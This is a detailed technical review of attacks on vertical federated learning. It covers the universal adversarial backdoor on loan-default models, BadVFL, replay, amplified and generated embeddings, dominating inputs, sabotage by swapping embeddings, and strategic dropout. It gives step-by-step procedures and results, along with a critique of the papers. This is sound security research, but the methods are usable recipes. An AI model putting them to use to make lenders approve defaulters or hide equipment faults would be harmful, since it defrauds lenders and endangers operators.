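The attack applies to tasks with two classes, one much rarer than the other. In credit scoring, class 1 is borrowers who default and class 0 is borrowers who repay. The attacker first chooses a target class $\tau$. The trigger $\delta$ is a list of numbers, one for each of the attacker's features, all initially zero. During one pass through the training data, the attack repeats these steps for each batch.

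1. The attacker adds the current trigger to its own features in every record, computes the embeddings and sends them.
2. The active party calculates the loss with the true labels and returns a gradient for each sample.
3. The attacker ranks the samples by gradient length. Defaulters tend to have the longest gradients, because the model gives most borrowers a low probability of default. If the target class is 0, the attacker selects the $m$ samples with the longest gradients as probable defaulters. If the target class is 1, it selects the $m$ samples with the shortest gradients, which probably belong to borrowers who repaid.
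4. It calculates how each number in the trigger affects the loss on the selected samples and moves that number one step in the direction that raises the loss.
5. It cuts back any number that has gone beyond a fixed limit $\epsilon$.
6. It updates its bottom model with the returned gradients, as an honest party would.

If $S$ is the set of selected samples and $\alpha$ the size of a step, step 4 is

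$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\left( \sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial h_i} \cdot \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial \delta} \right)$$

This is the same chain rule that an honest party uses to train its bottom model, carried further back to the input features.

Raising the loss on a sample moves the model's prediction further from the true label. For a defaulter, that means a prediction closer to "will repay". The gradients depend on the true labels, so the attacker can use the labels without seeing them.

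Suppose the lending platform has two features, missed payments and income. Each unit of missed payments raises the logit for default by 0.5, and each unit of income lowers it by 0.3. If the model gives a defaulter a default probability of 0.05, the error $p - y$ is −0.95. The loss therefore changes by −0.475 per unit of missed payments and 0.285 per unit of income, to first order. The attacker lowers the trigger's value for missed payments and raises its value for income, so that anyone carrying the trigger seems to have missed fewer payments and earned more.

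A borrower who repaid and also had a predicted probability of 0.05 would push the trigger in the opposite direction, with rates of 0.025 and −0.015. These borrowers would counteract the defaulters if the attacker used the whole batch, so it has to select samples first. Choosing one of them by mistake does little harm in this case because their push is 19 times weaker than a defaulter's. The attacker has less room for error when it wants people to look like defaulters, because it then selects the shortest gradients, and a wrongly chosen defaulter may push about as hard as a correctly chosen borrower who repaid.

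### Why the attack lasts for one pass

Chen and colleagues describe the attack as an optimisation problem with two levels. With the trigger added to the attacker's features at both levels, as in their algorithm, it reads

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell\big( F(x_i + \delta; \Theta(\delta)), \, 1 - \tau \big)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \Theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\Theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big( F(x_i + \delta; \Theta), \, y_i \big)$$

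Here $F$ is the whole model and $\Theta$ contains the parameters of all parties. The upper line defines the trigger as the one that makes the model most wrong about the $M$ samples that the attacker believes are outside the target class. The lower line is ordinary training on all $N$ samples, except that the attacker's features now include the trigger. The attack alternates between the two levels, updating the model once and the trigger once for each batch.

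The two levels work against each other. The lower one teaches the model to classify triggered records correctly, which is how developers make models resistant to such perturbations. This trigger is also easy to cancel because every record has the same one. If the first layer of the attacker's bottom model computes $Wx + b$, then

$$W(x + \delta) + b = Wx + (b + W\delta)$$

and lowering $b$ by $W\delta$ removes the trigger's effect completely. A long attack would therefore give the model time to adapt. It could also make the model less accurate on clean data, which might alert the active party. For both reasons, Chen and colleagues limit the attack to one of the 100 passes through the training data. They call a pass an "iteration", a word that often means a single batch elsewhere.

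The active party stops returning gradients when training ends, so the attacker has to compute the trigger with a partly trained model and keep it for use on the finished one.

### Tests on loan records

Chen and colleagues tested the attack with two parties on two public sets of loan records. LendingClub comes from an online lending company, and Zhongyuan comes from a Chinese bank that released it for a competition.

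| | LendingClub | Zhongyuan |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | 86,291 | 9,000 |
| Test records | 21,573 | 1,000 |
| Share of defaulters | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| Attacker's features | 42 | 19 |
| Active party's features | 41 | 18 |

They divided the features at random, so each party had about half. Each bottom model had two layers and the top model had one. The results below are averages over five runs.

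| Dataset | Target class | Clean model's error rate | Attack success rate | AUC, clean model | AUC after the attack, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub | 0 (repays) | 32.2% | 99.5% | 0.9624 | 0.9626 |
| LendingClub | 1 (defaults) | 0.04% | 99.3% | 0.9624 | 0.9628 |
| Zhongyuan | 0 (repays) | 66.4% | 100% | 0.8577 | 0.8573 |
| Zhongyuan | 1 (defaults) | 6.5% | 89.7% | 0.8577 | 0.8574 |

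The clean model's error rate is the share of samples from the other class that it assigns to the target class without any attack. On Zhongyuan, the clean model predicts that two-thirds of defaulters will repay. The test set has about 168 defaulters, and about 111 of them would pass without the attack, so a 100% success rate means the attack gets about 57 more through. On LendingClub, the trigger adds 67 percentage points to the clean model's error rate. It adds more when the target is default, because the clean models rarely mistake a good borrower for a defaulter.

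The weakest result, 89.7%, also varied the most, with a standard deviation of 14.9 points. Four runs at about 97% and one at about 60% would produce these figures. Chen and colleagues suggest that the Zhongyuan model recognises too few defaulters to guide a trigger that imitates them well. Zhao and colleagues later saw a similar pattern when they tested nine other attacks on satellite images. Almost all the attacks worked best when the target was the most common class.

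AUC on clean data changed by at most 0.0004, so an active party that checks only the finished model's accuracy would notice nothing.

### The size of the trigger

A universal perturbation is usually small, but this one could grow large. The limit $\epsilon$ was 10 on both datasets, which the attack could not reach in one pass through the data. One pass through LendingClub takes 85 batches with a step of 0.08, so no number in the trigger can exceed 6.8. On Zhongyuan, 36 batches with a step of 0.2 allow at most 7.2. If the features were scaled to a standard deviation of 1, as is common for such data, the trigger could move a feature by about seven standard deviations, to values few real borrowers would have.

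Chen and colleagues argue that the trigger need not be inconspicuous, since the other parties never see the attacker's features. But the active party sees the embeddings, which may also look unusual. The paper's experiments do not measure how far the trigger moves the embeddings, or whether the loss rises noticeably during the poisoned pass. The stable AUC therefore shows only that the attack is hard to notice in the finished model's accuracy, and it might still be noticeable in the messages.

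### Target-class samples that stay correct

The attacker has no labels at prediction time either, so it may add the trigger to the data of people who already belong to the target class. If the trigger pushed good borrowers out of the "will repay" class, the active party might investigate. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure the attack robustness rate, the share of target-class samples that the model still classifies correctly when they carry the trigger. This rate was 100% in three of the four tests and 99.2% for Zhongyuan with default as the target.

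This measure helps distinguish a targeted attack from mere disruption. Feature flipping, a cruder attack, has the passive party multiply its embeddings by −20 during prediction. On LendingClub, with repayment as the target, it reclassified 52.9% of defaulters as good borrowers, but only 44.3% of good borrowers stayed in their class. A lender would soon notice so many unexpected rejections.

For the universal attack, the second measure adds little to the first. In a two-class task, a model that puts everyone in the target class scores 100% on both, and the universal trigger has nearly that effect. On Zhongyuan with repayment as the target, the model classified every triggered test applicant as someone who would repay. On LendingClub with default as the target, the model's accuracy on triggered records was 8.2%, little more than the share of real defaulters.

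The trigger moved nearly all applicants to the same side of the decision threshold but preserved part of their risk ranking. Among triggered records, the model still tended to give defaulters a higher probability of default than other borrowers, with an AUC between 0.66 and 0.77.

### How many samples and when to attack

When the target was repayment, selecting one sample per batch on Zhongyuan and ten on LendingClub was enough for a success rate close to 100%. With 50 samples, the rate on Zhongyuan was still 100%, even though an average batch there has only about 43 defaulters, so the selection must often have included other borrowers. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a wrongly chosen borrower has only a weak effect. On LendingClub, the rate with 50 samples fell slightly but stayed above 90%.

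The attack needed more samples when the target class was default. With 50 samples per batch, it reached nearly 100% on LendingClub and 89% on Zhongyuan. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's bias towards the common class. The selected gradients are also similar in length, which probably contributes because each mistake then has a larger effect.

Timing mattered little when the target was repayment. When the target was default, the attack's success rate came close to 100% at pass 20 on LendingClub and at pass 40 on Zhongyuan, but on LendingClub it was only about 80% near the end of training. Chen and colleagues suggest that shrinking gradients make the trigger harder to optimise. But the attacker uses only the sign of each gradient, so a tiny gradient moves the trigger as far as a large one. A better explanation may be that a well-trained model is confident about many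 defaulters, so their gradients are small too. An attacker looking for the smallest gradients would then select more defaulters by mistake.

### Whether training plants anything

In most backdoor attacks, as Zhao and colleagues explain, the attacker puts the trigger on training samples from the target class so that the model learns to associate the two. *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning*, by Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on the universal attack, gives the same description. The 2023 algorithm instead adds the trigger to every record in the pass, whatever its class, so the trigger carries no information about the label and the model has no obvious reason to associate it with either class.

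The original study offers only weak evidence that the poisoned pass changes the model in a lasting way. Chen and colleagues call the changes in AUC and other scores on clean data significant and treat them as a sign that the backdoor has entered the model, but the results above show that the AUC changes are tiny. They also report that the attacked Zhongyuan model recognised more defaulters, 36.8% compared with 33.6%, and attribute this to the greater variety of the poisoned data. But these figures had a standard deviation of five to six points between runs, so the improvement could easily be chance.

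The trigger may work without any planted behaviour. Because the top model has a single layer, it computes the logit as

$$z = w_A \cdot h_A + w_B \cdot h_B + c$$

where $A$ is the attacker, $B$ is the active party and $c$ is a constant. The activation function in the bottom models, LeakyReLU, has no upper or lower limit. A large enough shift in the attacker's features can therefore make its term outweigh the active party's, even in a model that has never seen the trigger. This would also explain why a trigger from pass 20 still worked after 80 further passes of clean training.

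Researchers could settle the question by training a control model on clean data only, starting from the same initial weights, and applying the finished trigger to it. If the success rate were the same, the poisoned training would have contributed only the gradients for computing the trigger. Chen and colleagues varied the number of samples and the timing but did not run this test.

The result is equally bad for a lender in both cases, because the attacker takes part in every prediction and can apply the trigger then. The difference matters to anyone who inspects the trained model for a backdoor, because the model may contain no trace of one.

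### Comparison with other attacks

Chen and colleagues compared their method with three existing attacks and a hypothetical attacker who could change the active party's labels, which a real passive party cannot do. This attacker added random noise to 1% of the training records and changed their labels to the target class.

In label replacement, the attacker needs a few samples that it knows belong to the target class. Targeted perturbation adjusts the attacker's contribution step by step during prediction and also requires label information. The table gives the attack success rates.

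| Attack | LendingClub, repays | LendingClub, defaults | Zhongyuan, repays | Zhongyuan, defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal adversarial backdoor | 99.5% | 99.3% | 100% | 89.7% |
| Hypothetical attacker with labels | 85.9% | 99.4% | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| Label replacement | 54.0% | 0.6% | 99.2% | 30.2% |
| Feature flipping | 52.9% | 55.7% | 10.6% | 95.2% |
| Targeted perturbation | 1.7% | 87.4% | 3.6% | 69.6% |

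The universal attack is the only attack without labels that does well in all four columns. However, the comparison probably makes targeted perturbation look worse than it is. With repayment as the target on LendingClub, targeted perturbation succeeded with 1.65% of defaulters, far below the clean model's error rate of 32.2%. With default as the target, 98.35% of defaulters stayed in their class. These two figures add up to exactly 100%, as do the corresponding figures for good borrowers and for Zhongyuan, and the standard deviations match. Both sets of results therefore almost certainly come from the same predictions, made by an attack that pushed everyone towards default, and can't be used to judge how well the method would push borrowers towards repayment.

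Label replacement and the hypothetical attacker used random triggers on 1% of the records, whereas the universal attack put an optimised trigger on all of them for one pass. The better trigger could account for part of the universal attack's lead. The test would be fairer if the hypothetical attacker used the same trigger.

### What the attacker has to know

According to Chen and colleagues, the attacker needs no auxiliary data or labels and only has to know that the task has two imbalanced classes. To choose a useful target, it must also know which class is rarer. An attacking lending platform that mixed up the classes would make its applicants look like defaulters. Shen, Huang and colleagues, who propose another attack in *Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2025), object that earlier methods assume extra knowledge about the task's labels. An attacker that knows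 the number of classes and their balance has less information than one with labelled samples, but it still knows something about the labels.

Chen and colleagues tested a system with a single-layer top model, where the attacker could have learned the number of classes and their balance from the directions of the gradients. The attacker could even have used the directions to sort every sample correctly, which makes ranking samples by gradient length the weaker method. The attacker cannot learn from gradients what the rare class means, though, and Zhao and colleagues doubt that a passive party would know this.

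The attack can't be applied directly to balanced classes, where gradient length doesn't reliably separate the two groups. With more than two classes, the attacker would also need a different way to select samples, and raising the loss would push a sample away from its true class without determining which other class it ends up in.

In the 2025 paper on defences, Chen, Xiang and colleagues replace the earlier label "honest-but-curious" with the more accurate "malicious passive party", but still assume the attacker follows the protocol for exchanging messages.

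### From loan records to IoT devices

In their 2023 preprint, Chen and colleagues present the attack as a threat to the artificial intelligence of things (AIoT), machine learning that runs on or with networked sensors and devices. IoT devices appear in their credit scenario only as a source of records, and the experiments included none. The researchers simulated both parties on one workstation with two graphics processors, using ordinary loan records.

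RDocumentation, a reference site for the R programming language, describes the fields in LendingClub's public data, which include the number of credit lines a borrower has recently opened and the number of bankruptcies on record. Other fields, such as the money recovered after a loan is written off, do not exist when a person applies.

Chen and colleagues do not name the 83 features they used. When their clean LendingClub model predicted a default, it was right 99.2% of the time. Such precision is unusual for a forecast made before a loan begins, so the features may well have included information from after the loan began. A lender would not have this information about a new applicant, so its model would probably be less accurate, as the Zhongyuan model was. The attack's success rates on LendingClub may not apply to such a model.

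The journal version, *Universal adversarial backdoor attacks to fool vertical federated learning* (2024), makes a narrower claim. Its title no longer mentions cloud-edge collaboration, and its abstract refers to finance and medicine instead of AIoT. This description fits the experiments better, because they support a warning about two organisations that score credit jointly, including when some of their data comes from phones or other devices.

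However, the algorithm does not depend on financial data. A factory might train a model to recognise machine faults from sensors that belong to different companies. Faults are rare, so the task would have the class imbalance that the attack needs, and a dishonest sensor owner could choose "normal" as the target class to hide faults in its own equipment. The attack needed the fewest samples in this direction, from the rare class to the common one.

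Its success there depends on conditions that the loan experiments did not include. With 16 sensors instead of two parties, the attacker would control a much smaller part of the top model's input, and a shift in that part might no longer outweigh the other sensors' features. A deeper top model could also respond less predictably to a large shift. Missing messages would matter mainly during the poisoned pass, when each lost gradient leaves the attacker with less information for computing the trigger.

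## Other ways one party can control or degrade predictions

The universal adversarial attack needs no labelled samples, but it only works on tasks with two classes of unequal size. Most other attacks can handle more classes but usually require the attacker to know a few labels or see the system's predictions. Some attackers plant a trigger during training, while others train honestly and attack only when the finished system makes predictions. An attacker may also only want to make the model worse.

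### Triggers planted with a few known labels

To plant a trigger without changing any labels, a passive party has to find enough training samples that already belong to its target class.

*VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker that starts from a known sample of the target class and uses the returned gradients to find more samples of that class. It puts the trigger into its embeddings instead of its raw features. *A GAN-based data poisoning framework against anomaly detection in vertical federated learning* (Chen, Zan and colleagues, 2024) describes this trigger as two positive numbers followed by two negative ones. The attacker chooses how strong to make the pattern and where to add it in the embedding.

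Two different attacks from 2023 are called BadVFL. The one in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (Xuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) requires only one known sample of the target class.

1. The attacker trains normally until it receives a gradient for its known sample.
2. In later batches, it picks five samples at random and sends the known sample's features in place of theirs.
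3. It compares the returned gradients with the known sample's gradient. If the cosine of the angle between them is above 0.6, it assumes that the sample belongs to the target class.
4. Once it has found enough samples, it gives each one the features of another random sample and adds the trigger.

Step 2 makes the attacker's contribution identical for every sample it tests, so any difference between the gradients comes from the label or the other party's features. After step 4, the poisoned samples share a label and a trigger, but the attacker's other features for them are unrelated. The trigger is then the only part of the attacker's data that reliably predicts the label.

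Xuan and colleagues tested the attack with two parties and poisoned 1% of the training data. Each party held half of every photo or film review, while for tissue images the parties held different images from the same patients. The trigger was a small white square in images and the word "[START]" in reviews. The last column shows an older attack, gradient replacement, in which the attacker trains its bottom model on triggered samples using the gradient of a known target sample.

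| Dataset | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy after attack | Attack success rate | Success of gradient replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | 81.0% | 80.7% | 95.0% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet photos | 79.6% | 79.5% | 93.2% | 19.2% |
| Breast tissue images | 91.9% | 89.5% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Film reviews | 85.6% | 85.0% | 99.0% | 52.0% |

Xuan and colleagues justify step 3 by stating that a sample's gradient equals the weight vector of its true class. The real gradient also depends on the predicted probabilities, so the test should work best early in training, when the model gives every sample similar probabilities. They also say that the attacker strictly follows the protocol, but in steps 2 and 4 the attacker sends one sample's features under another sample's ID.

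The attacker in *BadVFL*, the other paper with this name, starts with more labels, such as 40 labelled images for CIFAR-10. It trains honestly for the first 60 of 100 rounds, then uses its bottom model and the labelled images to estimate the labels of the training data. It chooses a target class and a source class whose samples it wants the system to misclassify. It then alters a tenth of the target class's training images so that their embeddings resemble those of source-class images with the trigger, and the top model can no longer separate the two groups.

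On CIFAR-10, this attack made the model classify 85% of aeroplane images containing the trigger as cars. Accuracy on clean images fell from 81% to 77%, which an attentive active party might notice. Poisoning only 1% of the target class left accuracy at 81% but reduced the attack's success rate to 61%.

The attack's success depended heavily on when the attacker switched to poisoning. Switching after 10 rounds gave a success rate of 35%, because the attacker's estimated labels were still poor. Switching after 90 rounds gave 37%, because too few rounds remained to teach the model the trigger. The attacker normally put the trigger in the part of the image to which its own classifier was most sensitive, and choosing a random position instead lowered the success rate from 85% to 62%.

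### Several compromised devices

*BadVFL* also reports a test with ten parties, in which one attacker with the full trigger succeeded 77% of the time and two attackers with half the trigger each succeeded 78% of the time. Splitting the trigger did more to hide the attack than to strengthen it, since accuracy on clean images was 77.5% with one attacker and 80.3% with two.

*Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies collusion between hacked devices in networks such as drones that report to a command centre or video sensors that each observe part of an object. A single hacked device may see too little of a scene to tell what it shows, so the hacked devices communicate over a hidden network of their own.

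1. Each hacked device shares its part of the samples with its direct neighbours in the hidden network.
2. It trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses samples and can generate new ones. Labels for fewer than 1% of the samples help it separate the target class from the others.
3. Each device lists the samples that it thinks belong to the target class, and the devices settle disagreements by majority vote.
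4. They replace these samples with generated ones that resemble the target class, and each device adds its part of the trigger.

None of these steps uses the returned gradients, so the active party can't stop the label inference by hiding or distorting them. On four image datasets, Lee and colleagues report a success rate 30% higher than two earlier attacks, with similar accuracy on clean data. The success rate also rose when more of the hacked devices could communicate directly. The tests used ordinary image datasets, so the drones are only an illustration.

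*Silent Poisoning* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents two attacks designed to make poisoned data look normal, one on raw features and one on embeddings. The first uses the returned gradients to find small changes to the features that alter what the model learns about the label. The second moves embeddings towards those of the target class. Both penalise changes that make the poisoned data statistically unusual, which the universal adversarial attack does not do.

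### Reusing embeddings that work

A passive party can also attack after training. *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* describes a replay attack in which the party stores its embeddings for samples that the system confidently assigns to the target class. It later sends one of these in place of another sample's embedding to change the prediction. For example, a lending platform could send a good borrower's embedding whenever a bad applicant asks for a loan. The replayed embedding comes from real data, so checking its values alone would not reveal the attack.

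A replayed embedding may be too weak if several honest parties contradict it. In *Is the Trigger Essential?*, Liu and colleagues deal with this by making the embedding larger. Their attacker records its embeddings during normal training, clusters them, and uses one labelled sample per class to identify the clusters. It then multiplies the centre of the target class's cluster by an amplification factor and adds a little random noise so that it never sends exactly the same embedding twice.

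Suppose a system approves an applicant when the contributions of four passive parties sum to a positive number. For a bad applicant, the three honest parties each contribute −1. The attacker's replayed embedding contributes +1, so the total is −2 and the system rejects the applicant. If the attacker multiplies its embedding by 3.5, the total becomes +0.5 and the system approves the applicant. Liu and colleagues recommend a factor slightly above the number of honest passive parties per attacker, which is 3 here. In their tests, the attack's success usually fell sharply once the factor exceeded twice that number.

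With four passive parties, the attack succeeded on 94% of MNIST digits and 85% of CIFAR-10 photos. The success rate fell as the features were divided among more parties, to 71% on MNIST with 28 passive parties and 54% on CINIC-10, another set of photos, with 32. The 100% success rate with one passive party means little, because the active party had no features and the attacker supplied the model's entire input.

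The attacker correctly guessed the labels of only 21% of CIFAR-10 samples. It could still control predictions because it needed just one embedding that the top model classifies as the target class. Poor guesses matter more if the attacker wants to change predictions for samples from one particular class, since it will often pick the wrong samples.

Liu and colleagues call this a triggerless backdoor, but it isn't a backdoor in the usual sense because the attacker plants nothing during training. The method closely resembles the "scale attack" that the *Hijack* paper uses as a baseline, in which the attacker multiplies the embedding of a random target-class sample by a number such as 10.

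### Searching for a stronger embedding

The *Hijack* paper's generation attack builds an embedding from scratch. The attacker needs to see the probability that the system gives each class. *Hijack* argues that this access is realistic because parties may need the probabilities to make their own decisions or to calculate how much each party's data is worth.

The attacker starts with an embedding $v$ of zeros and a set of samples that the system confidently places in the source class. It measures the gap $\ell$ between the highest probability of any other class and the probability of the target class. It then raises and lowers one number in the embedding by a small amount $h$ to estimate the slope:

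$$g_i \approx \frac{\ell(v + h e_i) - \ell(v - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is a vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. If the gap is 0.598 after raising the number in position $i$ by 0.01 and 0.602 after lowering it by the same amount, the slope is −0.2. The attacker subtracts the slope, which increases the number by 0.2 and should narrow the gap. The attacker repeats this 300 times, each time with a random sample and position, and can then use the finished embedding for other members of the source class.

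The process takes 600 predictions, all made with artificial embeddings, so an active party that limits or records queries might notice it. On the paper's bankruptcy data, however, 200 predictions were enough when the attacker held 30% of the features.

When the attacker held at least 30% of the features, the attack succeeded almost 99% of the time on three two-class tasks, on bankruptcies, advertisements and film reviews. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the success rate was considerable only when the attacker held more than half of each image. On photos of facial expressions, the attacker needed 90% of each image.

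A party with fewer features can increase its influence during training if it knows some samples of the target class. The attacker adds the same random noise to its embeddings for 1% of that class, so that the top model learns to respond to the noise. The attacker later starts its search from this noise instead of from zero. When the attacker held half of each CIFAR-10 image, this raised the success rate from nearly 60% to over 90%. The replay attack's success rate rose from 30% to 47%.

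The paper's best-known result comes from this combined method. An attacker with only 10% of the features achieved a success rate close to 90% on a two-class task, and the paper later reports a rate over 99% for the bankruptcy data. The bankruptcy figure may be inflated. The dataset covers 6,819 companies, few of which went bankrupt, and the researchers balanced the classes by oversampling before splitting the data into training and test sets. Copies or near-copies of the same bankrupt company could therefore be in both sets, which would make the test easier than predicting whether a new company will go bankrupt.

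Success also depended on which classes the attacker wanted to confuse. With 30% of each CIFAR-10 image, the generation attack made the model classify 87% of horses as deer, but only 0.01% of horses as cars. An average over all class pairs would understate the risk for some of them.

The importance of a party's features can matter more to an attack's success than their number. In a test on Android apps, one party held descriptions of the apps and the other held data about the permissions they request. The replay attack succeeded every time for the party with the permission data but only 22% of the time for the party with the descriptions. The generation attack succeeded every time for both.

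Adding parties can weaken or strengthen an attack, depending on how the features are divided. Liu and colleagues gave each party, including the attacker, a smaller share of the features as the number of parties grew, and their attack became weaker. The *Hijack* paper kept the attacker's share at 10% and split the remaining features among more honest parties, and its attacks became stronger. This is likely because several small parties working separately extract less useful information than one large party could from the same features.

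### Inputs that override the other parties

A replayed or generated embedding may fail if the other parties' evidence is strong enough. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, look for adversarial dominating inputs, which are records that produce the attacker's chosen result almost regardless of what anyone else sends. In formal terms, a record $x_A^*$ is dominating if the prediction $f$ hardly varies when the other party's record $x_B$ changes:

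$$\operatorname{Var}_{x_B}\big[f(x_A^*, x_B)\big] \le \epsilon$$

Logistic regression shows why such records exist. Suppose the logit is the sum of a bank's contribution, which is always between −4 and 4, and a lending platform's contribution, which is normally between −3 and 3. If the platform finds a record that contributes 10, the logit is at least 6 for every customer, so the predicted probability is above 0.997 and the bank's data has practically no effect on it.

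Pang and colleagues also prove that dominating inputs exist in the kind of neural networks used in vertical learning. An attacker can find one without access to the other party's model.

1. It recruits a few people who give the other party data that the attacker already knows. About 20 records were enough for MNIST. Some are slightly altered copies of others.
2. It pairs one of its own records with each of these records and observes the joint predictions.
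3. It compares the predictions for nearly identical records to estimate how much the other party's data still matters.
4. It changes its own record to move the predictions towards the target class and reduce the other party's influence, then repeats the process.

The researchers counted a record as dominating if it produced the target class when paired with at least 95% of the other party's test records. The table shows the share of the attacker's records that dominated before and after the attack. In the last column, the attacker kept its changes within each feature's normal variation.

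| Dataset | Before the attack | After unlimited changes | After limited changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit records | 25.0% | 99.0% | 54.1% |
| Vehicle data | 0.9% | 96.4% | 87.1% |
| MNIST digits | 0.9% | 78.8% | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 2.6% | 97.7% | 91.3% |
| Photos with text (NUS-WIDE) | 0.0% | 45.2% | 40.0% |

A quarter of the credit records were dominating without any attack, since one party's ordinary data can easily decide the outcome of a two-class task. A stricter standard makes the attack much harder in some cases. For example, when a record had to override 99% of the other party's records, only 4.9% of MNIST digits qualified after limited changes.

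A dominating input is a single record that overrides almost any record from the other party. By contrast, an attacker adds a universal adversarial change to many of its records, and the system still pairs each one with the other party's matching record. Pang and colleagues created universal changes for MNIST with a fooling rate of about 90%, but none of the changed inputs overrode 95% of the other party's records.

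An attacker who wants to get one applicant approved doesn't need an input that dominates whatever data the other party might hold, because the system will combine the attacker's record only with that applicant's data. Dominating inputs are still useful because the attacker usually can't see the other party's data. They could also earn the attacker money under some proposed payment schemes, which reward each party according to how much its data influenced a prediction. A party that makes everyone else's data irrelevant would collect most of the payment.

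### Making the whole model worse

Some attackers want the model to give wrong answers but don't care which ones. Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything. The term comes from a thought experiment about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors.

*Breaking Cross-View Associations* (Tasneem, 2026) presents a Byzantine attack on the links the top model learns between the parties' features. The attacker uses a small set of labelled samples to sort its data into groups that roughly match the classes. During training, it replaces each group's embeddings with embeddings from the group furthest away. When the trained system makes predictions, the attacker sends the correct embeddings.

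Suppose two parties each see half of a handwritten digit, and the attacker, who holds the right half, swaps its halves of 0s and 1s during training. The top model learns to associate the label 0 with the left half of a 0 and the right half of a 1. When it later receives two matching halves of a 0, the attacker's half counts as evidence for a 1.

After this attack, the model classified about 42% of MNIST digits correctly according to one of the paper's tables and 46% according to another. Accuracy was 46% on pictures of clothing and 66% on UCI-HAR, a dataset of human activities recorded with smartphone motion sensors. The paper doesn't give the accuracy without an attack, but Pang and colleagues' two-party model, which used a different network, reached 98% on MNIST.

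Simpler forms of sabotage did less damage. When the attacker swapped embeddings between random samples, the MNIST model was still 89% accurate, probably because it learned to ignore them. Consistently swapped embeddings, by contrast, carry information about the label, so the model learns to rely on them.

The damage from consistent exchanges should therefore appear only when the attacker stops exchanging embeddings. If the active party tests the model before then, the results may look good.

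The attack is stronger when the attacker knows more labels. On MNIST, accuracy was 78% when the attacker knew the labels of 0.5% of its samples and 31% when it knew 10%.

In an attack by Chen, Zan and colleagues, the attacker makes small changes to its own features. It first builds a stand-in for the complete model from its bottom model and a few labelled samples. It then trains a generator to produce changes that make the stand-in fail but leave the data looking normal. Poisoning 20% of the attacker's samples reduced the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, from 0.97 to 0.82 on MNIST and from 0.95 to 0.81 on CIFAR-10.

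### Faults that look like attacks

IoT equipment can fail in ways that resemble several of these attacks, so the active party may not be able to tell from one message whether a sensor is broken or its owner is dishonest.

| Ordinary fault | What the active party may see | Attack with a similar effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor stuck at its highest value | Unusually large embeddings that barely change | Amplified embedding or dominating input |
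| Sensor frozen on an old reading | A normal embedding that keeps recurring | Replay |
| Mixed-up sensor IDs or wrongly matched records | Normal embeddings that don't fit those of other parties | Exchanged embeddings |
| Noise or gradual drift | Embeddings that move away from their usual range | Small changes to training data |
| Flat battery or lost connection | No embedding | Deliberate silence |

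The pattern of errors over time can help to distinguish faults from attacks. Errors from a fault should vary with the condition of the equipment, such as its temperature, age or battery level, while errors from an attack should serve the attacker's interests, for example by always favoring the same company's customers. A single wrong prediction is not enough to show either pattern, and a stuck sensor can push every prediction towards one class, as an attack might.

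An operator doesn't always need to know the cause before acting. Replacing a sensor solves the problem whether the device is faulty or hacked, but a company that supplies half of the features is harder to replace.

As with shuffled records, a sensor that breaks after training should do more harm than one that produced nonsense throughout.

### When parties drop out

Missing embeddings are probably the simplest fault to detect, but they still affect predictions. Valdeira and colleagues greatly improved accuracy by handling them better, which indicates how much accuracy the standard approach can lose.

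*Reliable Vertical Federated Learning in 5G Core Network Architecture* (Mestoukirdi and Khanfouci, 2025) simulated a 5G core in which four network data analytics functions (NWDAFs) acted as passive parties. They helped to predict video streaming quality in a factory from 69 features. If an NWDAF was too busy to respond in time, the server replaced its embedding with zeros.

On average, the NWDAFs responded 80% of the time in one test and 62.5% in another. If they fail independently, all four respond in only 41% of rounds in the first test and 15% in the second. A system that needs every party would therefore fail in most rounds, even though each party is available most of the time.

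Mestoukirdi and Khanfouci's solution was to give the most important features to the most reliable NWDAFs. The operator of a 5G core can do this because it can store the data centrally and decide which function processes it, whereas a bank and a lending platform can't exchange features in this way. Compared with distributing features at random, the method reduced prediction loss by about 14.5% in the more reliable setting and 18% in the less reliable one. These figures may be too high, because the formula adds up absolute differences and would count any case in which the method did worse as an improvement. The researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the results don't show how many predictions changed from right to wrong.

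This design could also help an attacker, because each NWDAF forecasts its own reliability and the server gives the most important features to those with the best forecasts. A compromised NWDAF could report a falsely high forecast and receive the features that give it the most control over predictions.

If the system replaces missing embeddings with zeros, a party can also influence predictions by choosing when to respond. A lending platform could respond normally for good borrowers and claim a technical problem whenever its data would count against an applicant. The system would then judge that applicant without the unfavorable evidence, without the platform having to send a false value. The active party could look for this by checking whether one party fails to respond more often for people who later default.

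## Which assumptions the attacks depend on

A passive party that does not take part in a prediction cannot trigger a backdoor in it. Every attack depends on conditions like this, which researchers can create in an experiment but a real system may not meet.

| Assumption | Attacks that need it | Attacks that can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The active party can read each sample's embedding | Searching for yes-or-no features, training a decoder, crafted gradients | Solving for features from predictions and known weights |
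| A passive party can read each sample's gradient | Label inference from gradients, the universal adversarial attack, VILLAIN | Replay, label inference by colluding devices |
| The attacker knows the task or some labels | Most backdoors, model completion, swapping embeddings between classes | Sorting gradients into groups, random sabotage |
| The top model has trained layers | Backdoors that teach the top model a trigger | Reading labels from the signs of gradients |
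| The attacker has a large share of the features | Model completion, most searches for a stronger embedding | Some attacks with triggers in the embeddings |
| The attacker takes part in training and prediction | Planted backdoors, replay of embeddings from training | Label inference (training only), dominating inputs (prediction only) |
| The parties' records stay aligned | Label inference, attacks on a chosen person or device | General sabotage |
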